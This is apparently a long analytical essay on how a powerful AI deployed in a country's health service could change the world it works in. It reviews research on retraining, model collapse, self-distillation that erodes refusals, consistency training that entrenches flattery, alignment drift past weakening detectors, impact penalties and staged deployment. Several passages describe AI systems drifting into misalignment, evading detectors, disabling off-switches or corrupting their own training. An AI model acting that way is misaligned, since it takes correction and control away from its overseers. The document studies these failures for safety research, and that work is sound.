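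*AI models inherently alter "human values"*, a forum essay, goes further and argues that every influence changes people's values. In its example, Gail has a casual interest in archery, and a video recommender has perfect information about her interests. After three months of well-chosen videos, she is obsessed with archery and entering tournaments. Random videos would have changed her too, in some other direction. The essay concludes that there is no categorical difference between videos that preserve a person's values and videos that corrupt them. It is right that no option is neutral, but two kinds of influence can differ a great deal even with no sharp line between them. For example, teaching Gail to shoot is very different from hiding what the tournaments cost.

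For preferences, the last row of Carroll and colleagues' table gives a test. A system's influence is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that a person in state $\theta$ would expect from the system's policy, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Every version of the person that could come about must be at least as satisfied with the system as without it. A treatment for depression meets this condition if the patient wants it beforehand and is glad of it afterwards, but Bob's conversion does not, because his earlier self objects to it.

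A similar test for skills and beliefs is to switch the system off and compare people who have used it for a year with similar people who never did, on cases whose answers come from another source. If the users judge better, they have learned something, and if they judge worse, they have come to depend on the system.

The test for preferences rejects some changes that most of us would welcome, since a bigot may object in advance to losing his prejudice. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story behind a case can reverse our verdict even when the numbers stay the same. Suppose Bob hates exercise and would rate being made to do it at −100, but once fit he would rate it at +100. These ratings match those in the conspiracy theory case, so a rule based only on ratings can't distinguish the two, yet many people would now side with the later Bob.

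The test also requires people to judge a future they may not understand. Before the cures, the ministry's doctors would need to know what it is like to practise medicine that no human can follow. Only the system could describe this to them, and its description might itself persuade them to consent.

Switching the system off works as a test for colonoscopies because a laboratory can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma. That kind of check isn't available for a question like whether a country should have given up its clinics for implants. The comparison also needs people whom the system hasn't affected, and a superintelligence that had transformed a whole society would leave very few.

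In the 2018 discussion, Dai suggested that corrigibility could sometimes work against safety, since a corrigible system would accept correction even from people whose values it had corrupted. One researcher answered that the system could defer to people in some safe environment rather than to people as they happen to be. The ministry might, for instance, set aside a group of doctors who never use the system. Their judgment would stay independent, but after ten years they would know very little about the medicine they were supposed to judge.

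## Whether new training can repair dispositions in a world the system has shaped

The most important reply to the argument is that developers can keep training a superintelligence as the world changes. If the end of malaria creates situations that the system handles badly, they can collect examples of those situations and train it to do what people wanted. The argument's answer to this reply depends on its fourth premise, that feedback would not repair the failures in time.

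In *low stakes alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked out when retraining would be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A system in such a situation may behave badly for a while after its inputs change, but retraining corrects it before the errors add up to much. Its developers don't need to anticipate difficult cases and can deal with them as they arise.

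### When retraining would be enough

Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the system takes action $y$ at step $t$ and does what people want from then on. If $y^*_t$ is the action people would want and $y_t$ is the one the system takes, the step costs $U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)$. Each step begins in whatever world the last one left, so the costs add up to the whole shortfall:

$$U_0(y^*_0) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\left[U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\right]$$

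Self-induced shift needs no separate treatment here, because $U_t$ already counts how an action changes the situations that come later.

Christiano argues that continual training can keep the total shortfall over $T$ steps within $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$, which means that it grows no faster than $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. Here $\rho$ is the largest loss that one action can cause, and $k$ is the latency, the number of steps before training on new data can affect the system's decisions. If that expression gave the exact shortfall and $\rho$ and $k$ were both 1, the system would lose 10 units over 100 steps and 100 units over 10,000 steps, so its average loss per step would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

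The square root comes from a standard theorem about convex losses, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Christiano still expects something similar to hold, because whatever stops training from finding the best network would limit aligned and misaligned systems alike.

The reply has three requirements:

1. Each decision must have low stakes. The damage a system can do before retraining, $\rho k$, must be small compared with everything at stake. This rules out a system that could quickly corrupt its own training or take control from people.
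2. The feedback must be trustworthy. Christiano's proof assumes that training can use the true value of each action, including its later effects. He grants that nobody can compute this, and would settle for a good estimate.
3. The system must learn faster than the right answers change. The standard theorem compares a learner with a fixed target. Christiano thinks similar bounds hold for a changing one, but no method can follow a target that moves again before the data arrive.

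The malaria implant fails the first requirement if the ministry introduces it everywhere at once. But suppose the system closes one clinic a week for ten years. No single closure matters much, and developers can retrain the system after each one. Retraining will stop the closures early if the developers' feedback reflects the loss of doctors who can check the system's work, but if the feedback comes from patients who are pleased with their implants, every closure will score well and retraining will encourage the next.

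Christiano similarly warns that even in a world with so many safeguards that nothing big can change quickly, things could get worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand. He proposed the low-stakes case as a part of the alignment problem to solve first, and didn't claim that the real world is like it. With continual training, the system doesn't have to generalise far beyond its data, but the feedback still has to be right in conditions that nobody has met before.

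### Training on data the system has made

New training also needs new data, and a widely used system will have written or influenced much of what developers can collect. In the simplest case, a model learns from text that an earlier version wrote.

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare reaction to a drug, and a model learns from 1,000 real medical records to produce realistic ones. The chance that none of the real records contains the reaction is 37 percent. In that case the model would never produce it, and no later model trained only on its output could learn about it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, named this process model collapse. Rare events disappear first. Later the models' output becomes much less varied and barely resembles the original data. Sampling error alone is enough to cause this, and the limits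 of the models and the learning algorithm can add to it.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on encyclopedia text, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. Performance on the original text got worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation continued with text about translation into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

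Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the internet joins the old text instead of replacing it. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to the original stories and all later output. They found much the same for models of molecules. A model of faces still got slowly worse with accumulated data, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

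Their proof for linear models shows why keeping the old data helps. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, generation $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the data, and its noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much squared error:

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

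The error therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation, however many follow.

Much of the later work asks how much real data a model needs if nobody can tell it apart from generated data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, answered this for a model that estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve from everything collected so far. If $g_t$ is the generated share of batch $t$, $n_t$ is the size of that batch and $N_{t+1}$ is the size of the whole collection afterwards, the model avoids collapse exactly when

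$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-g_t)\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Any fixed share of real data in each batch, however small, satisfies this condition. But once more than half of each batch is generated, the estimate of the mean improves more slowly than it could, and the improvement becomes arbitrarily slow as the generated share approaches 100 percent.

Other researchers are more worried. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe recovery from collapse as nearly impossible, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can halt a model's progress. Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has collapsed only if its error keeps growing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as error much larger than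 the same amount of natural data would have given. A model that stops improving could count as collapsed under the second definition but not the first.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) calculates that, in a simple model, the number of retrainings before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Today's language models use such large datasets that, by this calculation, total collapse would take a very large number of retrainings, although rare events would disappear sooner.

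Most of this work assumes that the original data stay true. That is reasonable for grammar or the shapes of molecules, but hospital records from before the cures describe a world that no longer exists. Keeping those records in the training data would stop a medical superintelligence from forgetting rare diseases, but wouldn't teach it how to treat people who expect to live to 150. New records would teach it that, but they come from people the system has changed.

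*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this second problem. In each round, a model offers users several outputs, users tend to pick the ones that suit their tastes, and the next model learns from those picks. The users' tastes also move towards what the model produces. If the picks are the only training data, any output with a large enough early advantage eventually dominates both the model's outputs and the users' tastes. If developers mix in enough data from a fixed reference collection, the system reaches the same outcome whatever its starting point. The reference data stop an early advantage from determining the outcome, but somebody has to choose those data, and so must again decide whose preferences should count.

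### How self-training changes a model's conduct

A system could keep all its knowledge and still stop behaving well. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, October 2026) showed this with self-distillation, a method that developers use to improve models without human labels. One model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt and an extra cue, while the student receives only the prompt and learns to match the teacher's word probabilities. The updated student then becomes the next teacher.

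They used 20 harmful prompts, all of which the starting models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, handled safely. The cue was a harmless phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". They measured how often the models complied with 440 harmful requests that were not in the training data. With "Excellent" as the cue, compliance rose from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 percent for Phi-4. Performance on mathematics and instruction following stayed intact.

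A more realistic version replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user, who had instructions to accept refusals and at first praised them. Compliance still rose from 31 to as much as 64 percent. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the rise was larger in bigger models.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect, and that each round enlarges the change. A cue that told the model not to help caused no such rise, and neither did randomly chosen harmless prompts. However, the researchers could find harmless prompts that did cause it by using an already misaligned model to select them.

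The headline figures come from the stage of training at which the models complied most with harmful requests, so they describe a bad case rather than a typical one. Answering such requests is also a much simpler failure than resisting correction. The experiment shows that training on data with no visible fault can undo a disposition that nobody is checking. It doesn't show that Christiano's kind of training would fail, because although the simulated users praised early refusals, nothing in these runs corrected the models once they began to give unsafe answers.

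Self-training can also improve conduct. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example across several attempts at a question or several wordings of it. They first gave open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, which produced 108 faulty models. They then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs:

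| Fault | Share of runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in the scoring | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | 25% |

Africa and Mani think the difference depends on how coherent each fault is. A model that exploits scoring flaws does so in many different ways, so training it to be consistent with itself tends to remove the habit. A flattering model gives nearly the same kind of praise every time, so its flattery is already consistent, and the training usually strengthens it. They don't have a full causal explanation, and they had introduced all the faults deliberately. They also didn't test deliberate deception, but they expect it to be coherent too.

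Consistency training raised the rate of flattery by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models without prior training on human feedback, but the average change was close to zero in versions that had received such training. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to remove flattery before they begin consistency training. Developers of a superintelligence would first have to remove any coherent fault, including ones that nobody has noticed yet.

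### What models learn from text about AI

People will write about a system that transforms a country, and its successors will be trained on what they write. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from web text mixed with about 1 percent invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

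Each model then answered questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, it had to decide whether to build a successor that shared its developers' goals or one that secretly kept its own. Some questions covered situations from the invented documents and others did not. The models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

| Training text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
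|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and helped more than removing the discussion of AI. The benefit survived later training as a chatbot. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Adding the stories only in the last 1 percent of the initial training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After the chatbot training, the model trained on bad stories also behaved better than the ordinary one, which is hard to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

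This result and the experiment by Baines and colleagues together suggest that documents can give a model a good starting disposition, which later training can keep or destroy. In the Baines experiment, 164 contrary examples largely overrode what a model had learned from documents. The two results seem to conflict, but Tice and colleagues' chatbot training contained no examples chosen to contradict the stories. They also tested a small model by asking it to pick between options, without having it carry out a long task.

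Developers could use this to prepare a system for a changed world by adding accounts of AI behaving well in that world to its training data. People would also write such accounts without being asked. If the medical superintelligence behaves well and people describe it truthfully, their accounts of each version could make the next one better. But people can describe only what they notice. If nobody sees the loss of the clinics as a failure, people will write that the system ended malaria, and its successors will learn from those histories that a good AI behaves as it did.

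### Whether alignment wears away by chance

Retraining may also change a system in ways that no data or incentive favours. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (November 2025), by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, describes the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests.

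The hypothesis rests on a counting argument. There may be many more ways for a system to be misaligned while passing the tests than to be aligned, so random changes would be more likely to produce hidden misalignment. This argument works only if, among the possible settings of the system's parameters, covertly misaligned ones far outnumber aligned ones, training can move from one kind to the other without a noticeable loss of performance, and long training tends to end up in the larger group wherever it began. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims. They also point out that hiding misalignment from every test is a very specific way to behave, so it isn't obvious that random changes would tend to produce it.

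They built a toy model to see how fast drift might happen. It has 10,000 agents, all aligned at first. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and its misalignment would be either detectable or undetectable. Developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with aligned ones, whose traits they copy from the current population. Undetectable misalignment builds up, but more and more slowly, because agents that drift quickly tend to get caught. After $t$ steps, a typical remaining agent takes about $t$ more steps to drift. The share that drifts at each step is then roughly $c/t$ for some constant $c$, and the total loss of alignment is

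$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\frac{c}{s} \approx c\ln t$$

Alignment therefore falls with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the population loses 5 percentage points between steps 10 and 100, it loses another 5 by step 1,000 and has lost 25 in all by step 1,000,000. But the constant depends on the starting population. When few of the first agents were slow to drift, much more misalignment became undetectable before the rate fell.

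In a second, less comforting toy model, developers train a single system against a misalignment detector. Each correction makes the system more aligned but also makes the detector slightly less reliable, so the detector gradually stops catching small random shifts towards misalignment. Alignment eventually fell to zero, except when weakening the detector also reduced the system's performance enough.

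Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of current AI agents. One reason is that the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, seems mostly benign even though its developers didn't train it to be honest or harmless. Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment, but it was inconclusive. Further training caused little drift in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while in GPT-4o mini misalignment rose and then fell.

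The experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues a year later is stronger evidence that a model can drift when nobody selects for good behaviour. It doesn't support the claim about unreliable tests, because an ordinary test of refusals reveals the problem at once. More capable systems may be harder to test, and researchers have already seen models in training reason about how their current actions will shape later versions.

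### When repair can keep up with change

A simple calculation shows what continual training has to achieve. Suppose that each month, changes in the world make a share $c$ of the system's correct judgments wrong, and that retraining then corrects a share $r$ of all its wrong judgments. The share that is still wrong after retraining settles at the value of $x$ for which

$$x = (1-r)\left[x + c(1-x)\right]$$

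If 1 percent of judgments go out of date each month and retraining corrects half of the errors, about 1 percent of judgments are wrong in the long run. If the world changes ten times as fast, that share rises to 9 percent. If the world changes that fast and retraining corrects only a tenth of the errors, it rises to 47 percent.

A superintelligence would increase $c$, but it could also increase $r$. Clymer and colleagues note that AI systems can do a growing share of the work of finding and correcting drift. This could easily be enough for errors of skill, which failures expose. But correcting errors about what people want requires people who can recognise them, and those people don't get faster as the system does. Retraining could then keep the system's medical knowledge up to date while its understanding of what counts as a harm or an order became more outdated.

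Retraining can work even when the system has influenced the people who give feedback. Hardt (2026) proved in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can recover the part of an outcome that doesn't depend on the model, even when the model's influence is much stronger. His example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Suppose the watch time is a video's quality plus three times its prediction. A poor video has quality 1 and a good one has quality 2, but the platform starts by predicting 2 for the poor video and 1 for the good one. Ordinary retraining changes the predictions to 7 and 5, then to 22 and 17, so the poor video's lead keeps growing.

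Hardt's remedy is to penalise large predictions during training. With a suitable penalty, each new prediction is a sixth of the observed watch time. The predictions become 1.17 and 0.83, then 0.75 for both, then 0.54 and 0.71. The good video now has the higher prediction and keeps it, although both predictions are far too low.

This works in the example because the platform influences both videos equally. If each prediction added four times its value to the poor video's watch time and nothing to the good one's, the same penalty would lead to predictions of 0.5 for the poor video and 0.33 for the good one, which is the wrong order. A medical superintelligence could easily have more influence on people's opinions of implants than on their opinions of clinics. If those opinions came entirely from the system, there would be no independent part to recover.

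The latency $k$ in Christiano's bound depends on how long a mistake takes to appear in the data, as well as on how often developers retrain. If the loss of the clinics takes ten years to show in people's health, a developer who retrains the system every week will still wait ten years for the data that reveal the mistake, and the system will keep making decisions with the same fault in the meantime.

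## Limiting how far and how fast a system changes its world

Retraining works better when the world changes slowly. In the worst case calculated above, 47 percent of a system's judgments were wrong in the long run. If 1 percent of them went out of date each month instead of 10 percent, the same retraining would leave 8 percent wrong. Developers could therefore try to make the shift smaller, slower or easier to reverse. Removing a system's incentive to cause shift doesn't achieve this, because the system may still cause a lot of it by accident.

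### Charging an agent for its side effects

An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world more than a task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare two tasks. An agent that has to cross a room can walk around a vase, but an agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. Since a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, they subtract a penalty from the agent's reward $r$ instead:

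$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline, the state of the world used for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent goes around the vase and still makes the omelette.

Their choice for $d$ is relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to get to other states:

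$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\{0,\ B_i - A_i\}$$

There are $N$ possible states. $A_i$ is how easily the agent can reach state $i$ from its current state, and $B_i$ is how easily it could reach it from the baseline. Each is 1 if the agent is already in state $i$, smaller if getting there takes longer, and 0 if getting there is impossible. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

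Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, wrote the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could get on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty is a weight $\lambda$ times the average size of the change in the agent's ability to achieve $n$ auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. If an action lowers one ability from 10 to 4 and raises another from 5 to 7, the average size of the change is 4.

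The auxiliary goals needn't include what the designers want. Breaking a machine makes so many goals harder to achieve that even a random selection will probably include some of them. AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off could keep nearly all its abilities by disabling the switch. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this, but AUP's penalty would be large.

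### Results in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small worlds made of squares, each with one side effect to avoid, such as wedging a crate in a corner or disabling an off-switch. An AUP agent that planned ahead with a perfect model of the world avoided all five side effects. An agent using relative reachability failed two of the tests, though they expected it to pass if it had AUP's baseline and a penalty on gains. AUP worked with as few as five random auxiliary goals.

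A harder test was SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules and an agent can wreck them just by walking past. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, judged that both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. A year later, AUP worked in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal that a neural network derived from random exploration. On a task where new cells kept appearing, the AUP agent earned 111 percent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 percent of its side effects. On another task it removed only a quarter of the side effects, and on a third task it earned less reward than the ordinary agent. When the researchers set the penalty for side effects too high, the agent stopped moving.

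Impact measures have spread little since then. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), they apply only to fairly simple environments, partly because they require an agent to observe the state of the world.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP for language models. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score each action the agent might take. The penalty adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for a safe default, such as deferring to a person. The price then adjusts itself after every step:

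$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed at step $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average harm people will accept, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Harm raises the price, and safe steps lower it. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run average harm is at most $\alpha$ whatever situations the agent meets, so the guarantee also covers situations the agent has caused.

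They tried it on text adventure games with labels for unethical acts. In one game, an unpenalised agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5 percent and earned a reward of 54. With a target of 15 percent, the rate fell to 12.7 percent and the reward stayed about the same. With a target of 5 percent, the rate fell to 6.2 percent and the reward to 39.5.

### What counts as doing nothing after thirty years

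These tests lasted from a few steps to perhaps a thousand, and in most of them the agent could stop at any time without doing harm. Choosing a baseline is much harder for a superintelligence that has run a country's medicine for thirty years.

One baseline for measuring how much a system changes the world is the world as it was when people switched the system on. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a model of a sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a belt towards a hungry customer. The agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. A medical superintelligence with this baseline would have a reason to obstruct changes that people make for themselves, such as a new pension law.

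The penalty can instead compare the world with what it would have become if the system had never acted. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. It collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because without the agent the vase would have broken. In the same way, a system that had ended malaria would reduce its penalty by bringing malaria back. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that undoing old changes can do severe harm, since people have made decisions that rely on them. After thirty years, for example, families would have settled in places that malaria once made dangerous. The system might also be the only one able to estimate what the country would have been like without it.

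AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. But doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. If a medical superintelligence did nothing for a week, many patients would die, so it could cause any smaller harm without being penalized.

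This baseline also moves with the world, so small changes add up. Suppose a system makes 20 percent of a country's medical decisions without a doctor and is allowed to raise that share by 1 percent of its current value at each step. After 100 steps the share has grown by a factor of $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$, to 54 percent. The penalty doesn't cap the total change, because the system still gains from any change whose reward exceeds its penalty. If closing a clinic gives the system 1 point and a penalty of 0.5, it gains by closing every clinic in the country. If the baseline were the world without the system, each closure would add another penalty of 0.5 at every later step, and the system would close none, even those that nobody needed any more.

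The system would also have no reason to repair what it had done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. We want it to close the door behind it, but a penalty that compares only single steps doesn't reward it for doing so. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that discourages putting the vase back and encourages closing the door. In the ministry's case, the closed clinics would become part of the baseline, and reopening them could incur a penalty.

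Slow effects are also easy to miss. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps. If it disables the switch on the first step, comparing this with waiting one step gives a penalty of 1, because the agent could still disable the switch after waiting. Comparing it with being shut down would give a penalty of 250, at the discount rate their agents used. They fixed this by simulating nine steps ahead. For the implants, the simulation would have to cover at least the ten years before the clinics close.

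Overman and Bayati's guarantee weakens with delay too. If harm takes up to $D$ steps to appear, the limit on average harm after $t$ steps is $\alpha$ plus at least

$$\frac{D+1}{t+1}$$

For a system that makes one decision a week and whose harms take ten years to appear, $D$ is 520. After ten years the extra term is about 1, so the guarantee would hold even if every decision so far had been as harmful as possible. After a century the term is still 0.1. The method also needs a default action that does no harm and someone who can recognise harm when it appears. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because it controls only an average.

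### Why greater ability makes impact harder to measure

A system that predicts the consequences of its actions in detail will find that almost everything it does changes the distant future, if only by altering the weather. Lindner and colleagues expect such a system either to do nothing or, if the penalty for changing the world is smaller, to cause real harm that the penalty can't distinguish from harmless disturbance. Telling harmful changes from harmless ones requires some account of what people value. Naiff and Goel give the example of an AI that finds it has slightly disturbed the planets' orbits. If impact is measured by the mass moved, killing everyone on Earth would be a trivial change by comparison.

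Another weakness of AUP is that it measures the agent's abilities, not ours. Turner and colleagues showed that it gives only a small penalty to actions the agent can easily reverse. A superintelligence might be able to rebuild a clinic in a day, so closing one would hardly change what it could achieve, but the doctors who had worked there could suffer a permanent loss. A more capable system might therefore receive a smaller penalty for the same closure. Naiff and Goel report that the penalty covers only the first agent's abilities, so a system might also avoid the penalty for gaining power by building a second system that it doesn't control.

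### Testing a system among people who react to it

Developers could also try to measure the shift before a full release. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (November 2025) does this for vehicles that have to avoid one another. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a record of past prediction errors into a safety margin that will cover a new error with a chosen probability. This works only if the new case resembles the recorded ones, and other drivers react to the margin. The method therefore repeats three steps:

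1. Run the controller with the current margin and record how every vehicle moves.
2. Compute the margin $\hat q$ that this record calls for.
3. Change the margin from $q$ to $(1-\gamma)q+\gamma\hat q$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and start again unless the margin has almost stopped changing.

The margin settles if the most it can change per unit change in the vehicles' behaviour, multiplied by the most their behaviour can change per unit change in the margin, is below 1. This condition resembles the threshold for repeated retraining, and sudden jumps in behaviour can break it in the same way.

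In simulations with two vehicles, 43 percent of runs without a margin ended in a collision. A margin computed once prevented all collisions but made the car so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. The car reached its goal in 90.5 percent of those runs. With the repeated method, it reached its goal in 96.5 percent of runs and collided in 0.5 percent.

With three vehicles, the margin computed once was too small. It missed another vehicle's true position 40 percent of the time, but the target was 10 percent. Repeating the calculation lowered this to 11 percent, and retraining the predictor in each round lowered it to 7 percent. But in extra rounds without retraining, the margins began to change again, so the point where they had seemed to settle was unstable.

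The method finds a safe margin by trial and error, and the early trials go badly. That is acceptable in a simulator if the simulated drivers react as real ones would. Trivedi and colleagues propose a broader kind of test, dynamic evaluation, which also depends on participants reacting realistically. An ordinary evaluation scores a policy $\pi$ on a fixed distribution of cases $\mathcal{D}$. In a dynamic evaluation, the people or programs in the test learn from the system's behaviour and change their own, so the distribution $\mathcal{D}_\pi$ depends on the policy.

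For the ministry, this could mean a simulated country in which patients, nurses, insurers and rival AI systems adapt to the medical system over many simulated years. They would have to pursue their own aims, since random or scripted changes would reveal little about real use. Designers would also have to decide how far each side models the other's model of it, which outcome of the joint behaviour to measure, and how to compare scores between runs. Trivedi and colleagues know of no method that does all of this. Experiments in which real people return for several sessions are more realistic, but can't show what thirty years of dependence does to a profession. A simulation could cover thirty years, but only by assuming how fast doctors lose their skills, which is one of the things the ministry most needs to find out.

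### Changing the world in stages

People might learn from a limited release what no simulation can show. Carlsmith's suggestion of short stages fits well with a baseline that resets after a fixed period, which Naiff and Goel consider a reasonable compromise. For example, the ministry could let the system change any important feature of the health service by at most 10 percent from its level at the start of each five-year period. Over ten periods, a feature could still grow to 2.6 times its original level. But people would have ten occasions to test whether the system still obeyed a stop order in the new conditions, and to refuse the next stage.

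The stages have to last long enough for the slowest important effects to appear. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can update an AI system in days, while laws, skills and customs take months or years to adjust. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is often too entrenched to correct easily by the time its harms are undeniable. Starting in one region would help with both problems, because the other regions would keep their clinics and their doctors would provide an unaffected comparison group, which would not exist if the whole country had changed.

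Small steps can steady a system when its predictions provoke too strong a reaction in the opposite direction, but they only slow feedback that reinforces itself. Suppose a festival would attract 10,000 people, but 1,500 stay away for every 1,000 in the forecast. If the organisers replace each forecast with the latest attendance, a first forecast of 5,000 leads to 2,500, 6,250 and then 625, and the swings keep widening. If they move only halfway each time, the forecasts are 5,000, 3,750, 4,063 and 3,984, and they settle at 4,000. But if every 1,000 in the forecast attracts another 1,500 people, the forecasts keep growing even when the organisers move halfway. The same applies when people trust a system more the more they depend on it. Small steps give them time to notice, but someone still has to decide to stop.

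### The price of waiting

If a disease kills half a million people a year, a two-year pause before treating it everywhere would lead to a million deaths, mostly among people who never agreed to the pause.

A developer that holds back also limits only the shift its own system causes. If a rival releases a superintelligence without staging the release, the world changes anyway, and the cautious developer's system faces unfamiliar conditions as external shift. Waiting is much easier to justify if rivals wait too. Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition produces cooperation only under certain conditions, including repeated dealings between identifiable partners and a way to punish cheating before its damage builds up. They think AI deployment generally does not meet these conditions. A few governments that can inspect one another's data centres might come closer.

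Strict limits could also lead the system to stop the world from changing at all. The ministry can reduce this danger by limiting only the system's own effects and leaving people free to change what they like. But when nurses leave their jobs because of something the system invented, it is hard to say whether that change is the system's effect or the nurses' choice. If the system makes that judgment, it also decides which of people's choices to resist.

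The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a delay is temporary, while losing control to a system that resists correction may be permanent. Suppose stages delay all the benefits by 20 years. If a good outcome would last 1,000 years, the delay loses 2 percent of it, and stages are worthwhile if they lower the chance of permanent failure by more than about 2 percentage points. If we count only the next 50 years, they must lower it by more than about 40 points. Nobody has measured how much stages would reduce the risk. The calculation overstates the loss from delay, however, because the first cures would arrive in the first stage.

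The delay improves safety only if someone can still judge the results at the end of each stage. The ministry would have to keep some doctors practising without the system and teach them enough of the new medicine to question it. Their patients would probably get worse care in the meantime, so the ministry would need patients who volunteer.
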